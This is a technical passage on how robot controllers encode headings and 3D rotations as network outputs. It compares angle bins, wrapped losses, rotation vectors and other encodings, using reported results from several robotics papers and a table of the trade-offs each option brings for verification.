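The imitation controller in Zhou and colleagues' *RoCUS* avoids averaging headings by scoring 100 heading bins. Its network takes 18 inputs, the robot's position and 16 distance readings from a laser scanner, and has two hidden layers of 200 units. Each bin is 3.6° wide, so the centre of the correct bin is at most 1.8° off. The robot moves 0.03 units per step, so the sideways error is less than 0.001 units per step.

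An ordinary classification loss does not account for the distance between bins. It treats the bins on either side of the cut like any other two, but it also penalises a miss by one bin as heavily as a miss by half a turn. An engineer who wants to give partial credit to neighbouring bins has to treat the first and last bins as neighbours.

The controller must also select one bin instead of averaging across bins, because an average of bins on either side of the cut would bring the fault back.

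With bins, the network can also give high scores to both sides of an obstacle but not to the middle. Zhou and colleagues' robot still got stuck at obstacles in about 10% of runs, which they attribute to its limited view and lack of memory.

A verifier can treat each bin as a separate case. Within a case, the heading is fixed, so its cosine and sine are constants and the motion is exactly linear. The region where one bin has the highest score is also easy to describe, using 99 linear comparisons between scores. The difficulty is that there can be up to 100 cases at every step.

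### A loss that wraps the error

The engineer can also keep a single angle as the output and change only the loss. *Beyond Data Scaling* does this for VLAct, a large model that takes in images and written instructions and controls robot arms. Its training data come from several kinds of robot, and equivalent joint angles can appear as different numbers. The team first wraps every absolute joint angle into one interval. They then add a term to the loss:

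L_wrap = |wrap(â - a)|

Here a is the target and â is the prediction. For a target of -3.1 and a prediction of 3.1, the plain error â - a is 6.2, so training lowers the prediction toward -3.1, the long way around the circle. The wrapped error is 6.2 - 2π, or about -0.08, so training raises the prediction slightly, toward 3.18, which is the same angle as -3.1.

The paper adds this term to the model's original loss instead of replacing that loss, so the repair is incomplete. If the original loss is the absolute error, it pushes the output down exactly as strongly as the new term pushes it up, and the two cancel. If it is the squared error, its downward push is about 12 times as strong and outweighs the new term. Using the wrapped error alone would be better for an output that has to work near the cut.

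The team tested both changes on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. The success rate rose from 75.5% with raw angles to 78.6% with wrapped targets, and to 80.5% with the added loss term. The 1.9-point gain from the loss term is modest, and the team reports only one score for each variant in the ablation, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain would remain if the training were repeated.

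A wrapped loss can remove the ground robot's documented fault. Just below the x-axis behind the obstacle, the stored heading is 6.17. A wrapped loss treats an output of -0.11 as equally correct, because it is the same direction. The network's output can therefore change smoothly from 0.11 above the axis to -0.11 below it.

But on a loop close to the obstacle, the desired heading makes a full turn, and a single continuous output can't follow it and still return to its starting value. If the output is smooth behind the obstacle, the jump moves to the front, where it also leads to collisions. More training narrows the band around the jump but doesn't remove it. The wrapped error changes sign where the output passes through the opposite of the correct heading, so training pushes the outputs on either side of that point apart.

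With a wrapped loss, training also determines where the jump will be, and two runs on the same data may put it in different places, so a tester has to sweep all the way around the obstacle. With a plain loss and headings from 0 to 2π, the tester knows to look at positions where the correct heading is close to due right.

The limitation matters less for robot arms. A joint with mechanical stops that prevent a full turn can't wrap around, so a single number can describe its angle across its whole range.

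### Mixed results in three dimensions

Researchers have compared encodings far more often for three-dimensional rotations, such as those of drones and robot arms, than for plain headings. Recent experiments have not shown that the six-number encoding, which keeps two columns of the rotation matrix, beats shorter ones, even though no encoding with fewer than five numbers is continuous over all rotations.

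Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SLA*, trained a model for robot arms with four encodings for the rotation of the robot's hand. Schuck and colleagues compared encodings in reinforcement learning, with tests that included picking up a cube and placing it in a given position and orientation. Both papers found that rotation vectors worked best. A rotation vector has three numbers and points along the axis of the rotation, and its length is the angle.

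| Encoding | Success in SLA | Success in placing the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation vector | 79.2% | 69.8% |
| Quaternion | 74.3% | 46.7% |
| Euler angles | 65.5% | 32.3% |
| Six numbers from the rotation matrix | 62.9% | not tested |
| Full rotation matrix | not tested | 54.1% |

Rotation vectors are not continuous over all rotations. Half a turn about one axis is the same as half a turn about the opposite axis, so the vector can flip when its length reaches π. Rotation vectors did well because both teams used them for small rotations relative to the robot's current orientation. In Schuck and colleagues' tests, the robot could turn by at most 18° per step, so the vector's length never had to exceed 0.31, a tenth of π. In the plane, such a vector is a relative heading with a limit on the turn.

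Schuck and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which the robot had only an orientation to control, and found that rotation vectors worked better for relative rotations than for absolute orientations. They trained each variant 50 times with three common algorithms. The average rewards, where values closer to zero are better, were -8.4, -7.1 and -6.4 with absolute orientations and -5.4, -2.9 and -3.5 with relative rotations. About 1.5 points of the improvement came from scaling the output to the turns that the robot could make. Rotation matrices, which are continuous everywhere, gained nothing from the switch to relative rotations and did much worse with one of the algorithms.

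Schuck and colleagues advise against Euler angles. Besides the cut, Euler angles have orientations at which two of the three angles describe rotation about the same axis, and near these orientations a small rotation can require large changes in the angles. Yet on two drone tasks, relative Euler angles ranked second, behind rotation vectors. A drone that stays roughly upright never gets near these orientations, and for small rotations Euler angles are almost the same numbers as a rotation vector.

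The gap of nearly 14 points between the two in SLA is therefore puzzling. For turns of 0.1 radians about two axes, the encodings differ by only about 0.005. One possible reason is that the rotations were not always so small. The model plans a series of movements at once and expresses each relative to the starting pose, so the later ones can be large. All four variants also started from a model already trained on rotation vectors, which may have favoured that encoding.

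The six-number encoding has its own drawback for small rotations. A turn of 0.1 radians about the vertical axis changes two of the six numbers by about 0.1, while the same turn about either horizontal axis changes only one. A squared-error loss therefore weights errors about the vertical axis twice as heavily. It is unknown whether this explains the encoding's last place in SLA. In Schuck and colleagues' tests, six numbers and the full matrix performed about equally well.

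So these results don't contradict the continuity theory, which is about outputs that must cover every rotation. When the outputs stay in a small region with no jump, continuity outside that region doesn't help, and the number of outputs, their scaling and the exploration noise can matter more.

Relative rotations help only if the software computes them correctly. Li and colleagues found that subtracting Euler angles turns a small movement across the cut into a value near 2π or -2π. Such outliers also harm the other examples, because training rescales the data by the range between their 1st and 99th percentiles. For example, a turn of 0.1 would become 0.33 if that range were -0.3 to 0.3, but 0.016, about 20 times smaller, if outliers stretched the range to ±6.2. Li and colleagues avoid this by combining the two rotations as matrices before encoding the result. For a plain heading, the wrapped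 difference also avoids the problem. All four variants in their ablation used the correct method, so the scores don't show how much the subtraction would hurt performance.

### The options side by side

| Option | Is the cut removed? | Is a left-right choice handled? | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine as inputs | Yes for the input, no for the output | No | Boxes around the pair include impossible headings, so it is better to keep the angle in the state |
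| Cosine-sine pair as output | Yes | No, the robot may shuttle or stall | Questions about direction become linear, but bounds on the motion fail near the zero vector |
| Velocity components as output | Yes | No, the robot may slow down and stall | Simplest, if the robot can move in any direction |
| Relative heading or turn rate | It moves to targets directly behind, and a limit on the turn can put it out of reach | No, the robot may drive straight on | The heading joins the state, and the tool must handle its cut |
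| Angle bins, choosing the highest score | Yes | In part, because the robot can pick a side but may not keep to it | Linear motion within each bin, but up to 100 cases per step with 100 bins |
| Wrapped loss with a single angle as output | No, although the jump may move somewhere harmless | No | The network is no harder to analyse, but the position of the jump is unknown in advance |
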